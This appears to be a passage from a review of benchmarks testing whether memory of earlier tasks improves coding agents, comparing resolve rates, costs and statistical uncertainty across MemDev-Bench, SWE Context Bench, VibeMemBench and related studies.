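- Neither the memory nor the web gives away the solution.
- The agent attempts each task several times under each condition.
- A program runs tests on the finished code.

Leaked solutions can raise an agent's score much more than memory does. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemDev-Bench*, gave an agent without memory 344 problems from SWE-bench Verified and open access to the web. The agent often retrieved the published fix and resolved 93% of the problems. When they blocked search engines, code-hosting sites and the repository's version history, it resolved 73%. The largest gain from memory on the tasks that this agent usually failed was 7.3 points.

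Repeated runs matter because an agent's results vary even under identical conditions. Chen and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 without memory three times on the 99 tasks used to test REM, and it fixed 23, 26 and 25 bugs. Renor, whose reminder experiment measured how often results change by themselves, calculated that with one run per condition, a test of 48 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 18 points, and a test of 98 tasks has the same chance of detecting an effect of about 12. Few memory systems claim improvements that large.

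Even tests that run the code can miss a useful lesson, as the payments tests would miss the one about seconds.

### Why recalling a conversation is a different skill

Many memory benchmarks don't involve code. The well-known LoCoMo benchmark gives a model up to 35 sessions of conversation and asks questions about them. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) points out that such tests score an answer, whereas an agent has to change something, so a test for agents should check the result of the change.

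Scores on the two kinds of test can differ widely. According to the 2026 survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, models that were nearly perfect on LoCoMo scored 40% to 60% on MemoryArena. In MemoryArena, an agent browses the web or makes plans, and later steps depend on what it learned in earlier ones. A question also contains a cue about what to look for, which the timeout edit lacks.

### The right summary and the wrong one

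Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Context Bench*, looked for pairs of related tasks in real projects. They started with 1,100 SWE-bench problems and found 376 more tasks linked to them by references between bug reports or pull requests (sets of code changes that developers submit for review). Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 attempted the original problems first, and the researchers saved its full trajectories and closing summaries.

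They then compared several ways of supplying this material on a subset of 99 related tasks, with one run per task.

| What the agent had | Tasks solved, of 99 | Cost per task |
|---|---:|---:|
| No earlier work | 26 | $0.79 |
| All the trajectories, to choose from | 26 | $0.98 |
| The trajectory of the related task | 27 | $0.77 |
| All the summaries, to choose from | 22 | $0.91 |
| The summary of the related task | 34 | $0.85 |

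A short summary helped when the researchers chose it. When the agent chose, it found the right summary only about a third of the time and solved fewer tasks than with no memory. Three memory products fell in between. Mem0 solved 24 tasks, OpenViking 29 and Supermemory 30. On all 376 tasks, the right summary raised the resolve rates of five agents by 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points.

These figures probably overstate what memory can do. In at least 113 of the 376 pairs, the same pull request resolved both tasks. That pull request supplies the fix and the tests for both, so an agent that repeated a correct earlier solution would pass. The benchmark also doesn't enforce time order, as Chen, Liu and colleagues note.

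The 8-task gain hasn't held up well either. In the REM tests by Chen and colleagues, giving the same model the right summaries didn't change how many of the same 99 tasks it solved. Those tests used a different harness, which may explain part of the difference. Chance may also explain part of it, because the gain was only about twice the shift that chance would typically produce on a set this size, and it was the best result among several conditions.

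### Experience that had already helped once

*VibeMemBench* (2026) gives memory a better chance to help, because some past experience had already helped a reference model on each of its 111 tasks. The tasks come from 90 repositories. Under a third are bug fixes, and the others include new features, interface changes and configuration work.

For each task, the researchers searched earlier work in the same repository for similar fixes. A model condensed each one into a short record of the bug type, cause, fix and lesson. The reference model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then tried the task four times without memory and four times with each record. The researchers kept a task in the benchmark only if a record raised the model's success rate, and they permanently paired the task with the record that raised it most.

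The reference model solved 43.2% of its attempts without memory and 78.6% with the chosen records, but much of that gain may come from how the records were chosen. With four attempts at each task, a useless record will sometimes look helpful by luck, and keeping the best of several candidates makes this more likely. Giving the same records to five other models, again with four attempts at each task, was a fairer test.

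| Model | No memory | With the chosen record | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1% | 67.1% | 0.0 (−5.6 to +5.9) |
| GLM-5 | 55.0% | 57.4% | +2.4 (−2.3 to +7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.8% | 80.4% | +3.6 (−0.9 to +8.1) |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 69.8% | 74.3% | +4.5 (−0.2 to +9.5) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.1% | 80.2% | +1.1 (−2.9 to +5.4) |

No model did worse, and the average gain was 2.3 points. But every interval includes zero, so for any one model the records may have made no difference.

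The researchers also checked whether any added text would have the same effect. They gave three of the models a passage about cooking dumplings, the weather and a cat asleep on a sofa. Resolve rates fell by 0.7 to 3.4 points, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gains. The control is rough because the passage and the real records differed in length.

#### What four memory systems retrieved

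In a second experiment, four memory systems (Mem0, SimpleMem, MemoryOS and A-MEM) had to find useful experience themselves. Each processed the repository's whole history and returned one record, which the agent received before it started work. The experiment tested each system with three models, making twelve pairings.

In eleven of the twelve comparisons, the memory system did worse than no memory, by 0.2 to 5.5 points. The exception was MemoryOS with GLM-5, which gained 2.0 points. Only the loss with Mem0 and GLM-5 had an interval that excluded zero, and one such result in twelve could be due to chance. The eleven losses are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the four comparisons for each model share the same no-memory runs. If those runs scored high by luck, all four systems look worse than they are.

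To explain the losses, the researchers examined 231 cases in which a memory system had lowered a model's score on a task. In 69% of them, relevant history had reached the agent, but the fix was missing from it or buried in it. MemoryOS and A-MEM tended to return raw pieces of transcript, while Mem0 and SimpleMem often reduced a fix to a general remark. In 16%, the system had never stored the useful history, and in 13% the agent failed despite a good record. Only three failures occurred because the system chose an unrelated record.

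A bad record can make an agent fail a task it could already solve. On one task from aiohttp, a Python networking library, A-MEM returned 334 lines about a different issue, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from solving the task in all four attempts to solving it in none. With Mem0's one-line record, it still solved the task every time.

The exact percentages are uncertain because two other models that labelled the same cases often disagreed about whether a record was irrelevant or just badly written. They did agree that the record itself was usually at fault.

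The researchers' test of why long transcripts do harm is less convincing. They took 62 of the bad results and deleted the lines that looked like instructions, which recovered an average of 0.60 successes per four attempts. Deleting the same number of other lines recovered 0.48, so they blame the text's length rather than its instructions. But they chose these cases because the results were bad, and they didn't rerun the original records. A second try would probably have gone better even with nothing deleted.

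They also argue that memory does little for a model that can already do the task. In 42% of the comparisons, the model had solved the task in all four attempts without memory, so its score could not rise. They therefore recommend supplying memory only when the agent is likely to struggle. That may be good advice, but chance produces the same pattern. The model was lucky on some tasks it solved four times and unlucky on some it never solved, so in a new set of runs both groups' scores tend to move toward the middle. With the passage about the cat, scores also rose on tasks with fewer than four successes and fell on those with four, for all three models.

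### Hard tasks and tasks the agent normally solves

In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues controlled how relevant the earlier work was. They paired 555 tasks with 4,869 earlier ones from the same repositories. A model and three senior engineers labelled each earlier task as strongly related, weakly related or unrelated. Every earlier change was finished before developers opened the pull request for the later task. Reviewers removed any earlier change that revealed the later task's solution.

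The main experiments used the 344 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked through the earlier tasks in order while a memory system kept records. The agent then attempted the later task three times with the memory frozen. The researchers tested five memory systems: A-MEM, Mem0, MemOS, Supermemory and Claude-Mem.

They first identified 133 hard tasks, which the agent had failed in at least two of three trial runs. They then reran the agent without memory, so that luck in the trial runs wouldn't distort the comparison, and it solved 35.3% of the hard tasks. The table gives averages for the five memory systems.

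| Earlier tasks in memory | Solved | Rescued | Harmed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Related only (3 to 10) | 39.9% | 11.7% | 7.1% |
| Related and unrelated (7 to 21) | 38.8% | 11.5% | 8.0% |
| Longer repository history (13 to 35) | 40.0% | 11.7% | 7.0% |

To calculate the last two columns, the researchers compared every no-memory run of a task with every memory run of it, which gives nine pairs. A pair counts as rescued if only the memory run succeeded, and as harmed if only the no-memory run did. If a task has *k* successes without memory and *m* with it, its shares are

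rescued = (3 − *k*)*m*/9 and harmed = *k*(3 − *m*)/9.

Subtracting the harmed share from the rescued share gives (*m* − *k*)/3, the change in the task's success rate. Chance contributes to both columns. If memory had no effect, a task that the agent solves one time in three would still show about 22% rescued and 22% harmed, so the net change is safer evidence than either column alone.

Individual systems ranged from no net gain for MemOS to a gain of 7.3 points for Claude-Mem, both with the longer history. When the harness placed raw trajectories in the context without any memory system, scores were between 37.3% and 39.6%. All these comparisons use the same three no-memory runs as the baseline, so if those runs scored low by chance, every system would look better than it is.

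Without memory, the agent succeeded 94.0% of the time on 50 tasks it normally solves. The five systems averaged 94.9% with related history, 93.5% when the history also included unrelated tasks, and 93.3% with the longer history. The drop from 94.0% to 93.3% is about one run in 150 for each system. With raw trajectories, the success rate fell from about 97% to 90% as the history grew.

If those 50 tasks are typical of the 211 that the researchers drew them from, the gain across all 344 tasks is between 1 and 2.3 points.

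#### When the agent trusts an old solution too much

The researchers also read the failed runs on 76 tasks that the agent had solved every time without memory. In 115 of those runs, they could see that a memory had influenced the decision that caused the failure. Most often, the agent had applied an old solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage, sometimes after finding the right file. In other cases, it relied on an assumption that no longer held. An agent could make this mistake by applying the lesson about seconds to a service that still uses version 1, where a timeout of 3 means three milliseconds.

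Agents can do worse as the number of out-of-date earlier tasks in the conversation grows. *Experience Rot* (2026) reports tests of tool use in which a field or value had changed since the earlier tasks. Agents succeeded 46% of the time with one out-of-date task in the conversation, 33% with three, and 26% with ten. When the earlier tasks were still valid, agents succeeded at least 97% of the time.

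#### Twenty-nine more systems

Chen, Liu and colleagues tested another 29 memory systems once each on 150 mostly hard tasks. The agent averaged 47.8% without memory. With the memory systems it scored between 46.0% and 52.7%, and 22 of them beat the no-memory average. A plain text search over the stored history scored 50.0%, matching or beating 16 of the more elaborate systems. Because each system ran only once, much of the ranking is probably due to chance.

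### Why the studies seem to disagree

The benchmark results for well-chosen experience conflict less than they seem to, since a true gain of about 2 points would fit the VibeMemBench transfer results, the overall estimate from MemDev-Bench and most of the SWE-ContextBench results. The conflict is sharper for Mem0 and A-MEM, two systems tested in both newer benchmarks. They lowered every model's score in *VibeMemBench* but raised scores by 2.8 to 6.3 points on the hard tasks of Chen, Liu and colleagues.

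Task selection explains some of this. The agent solved only 35% of the hard tasks without memory, which left a lot of room for improvement. The models in VibeMemBench already solved 55% to 70% of tasks in the runs that tested memory systems. Mem0 and A-MEM had no consistent effect on the 50 normally solved tasks in MemDev-Bench.

The two benchmarks also differ in when they supply memory. VibeMemBench gives the agent one record before it has looked at the code, while MemDev-Bench lets it search again partway through, when it knows better what it needs. The later search should help, but nobody has tested the same system both ways. Giving DeepSeek-V4-Pro two to five of Mem0's records at the start, instead of one, still left it 1.6 to 5.4 points below its score without memory.

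The two benchmarks also differ in who writes A-MEM's records. In MemDev-Bench, the agent writes them while it works, whereas in VibeMemBench the system produces them from finished transcripts. If badly written records cause most of the failures, this difference could matter as much as the timing.

Stronger models may gain less from these lessons, but the evidence is mixed. REM's memory lowered the scores of the two strongest models that Chen and colleagues tested, but they ran each condition only once. Zhu and colleagues found that the weakest agent gained the most and the second weakest the least. The gains in VibeMemBench don't follow model strength either.

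All the studies are also too small to settle whether lessons from earlier tasks improve later ones. Even with 444 runs per condition, VibeMemBench has a margin of error of about 5 points either way for each model. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many tasks.

### Fewer steps, but not always a lower bill

Memory can be useful if it saves work, even if it doesn't help the agent solve more tasks. Its effects on steps and cost are often larger than its effects on success, but they vary just as much.

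| Source and kind of memory | Change in steps | Change in input or cost |
|---|---|---|
| *VibeMemBench*, chosen record | 4% to 14% fewer | input from 21% lower to 1% higher |
| Zhu and colleagues, right summary, 376 tasks | 5% to 19% fewer tool calls | cost 13% to 45% lower |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues, five memory systems, hard tasks | from 10% fewer to 2% more | input roughly unchanged |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues, raw trajectories, hard tasks | 23% to 39% fewer | input about 2.5 to 5 times as high |
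| Chen and colleagues, one correct raw trajectory | 29% fewer | price-weighted tokens 70% higher |

Raw trajectories save the most steps. On the hard tasks, they cut the average from 185 steps to between 113 and 142, mainly because the agent searched less and read fewer files. Chen, Liu and colleagues think the trajectories keep details that the memory systems leave out, such as failed attempts and test results. But the harness resends the trajectories at every step, so total input rose from about 6 million tokens per task to between 16 and 33 million. Prompt caching would reduce the price of this repeated input, but the researchers don't give the cost in dollars.

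A shorter run doesn't prove that the agent used the memory. In VibeMemBench, an unrelated passage about a cat shortened DeepSeek-V4-Pro's runs slightly more than the chosen memory records did. The passage also cut GLM-5's average run from 77 steps to 69, while the chosen records cut it to 66.

The savings can also depend on which tasks are tested. Giving Sonnet the right summary lowered its average cost from $0.67 to $0.55 on all 376 tasks in SWE-ContextBench, but raised it from $0.79 to $0.85 in a separate test on 99 tasks.

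The token counts in both newer benchmarks exclude building the memory, but Zhu and colleagues recorded what it cost. Processing 300 trajectories cost $0.24 with Mem0 and $18.96 with OpenViking, which also took more than nine hours. OpenViking lowered the cost of each later task by 26 cents, so a team would need about 73 related tasks to recover the $18.96.
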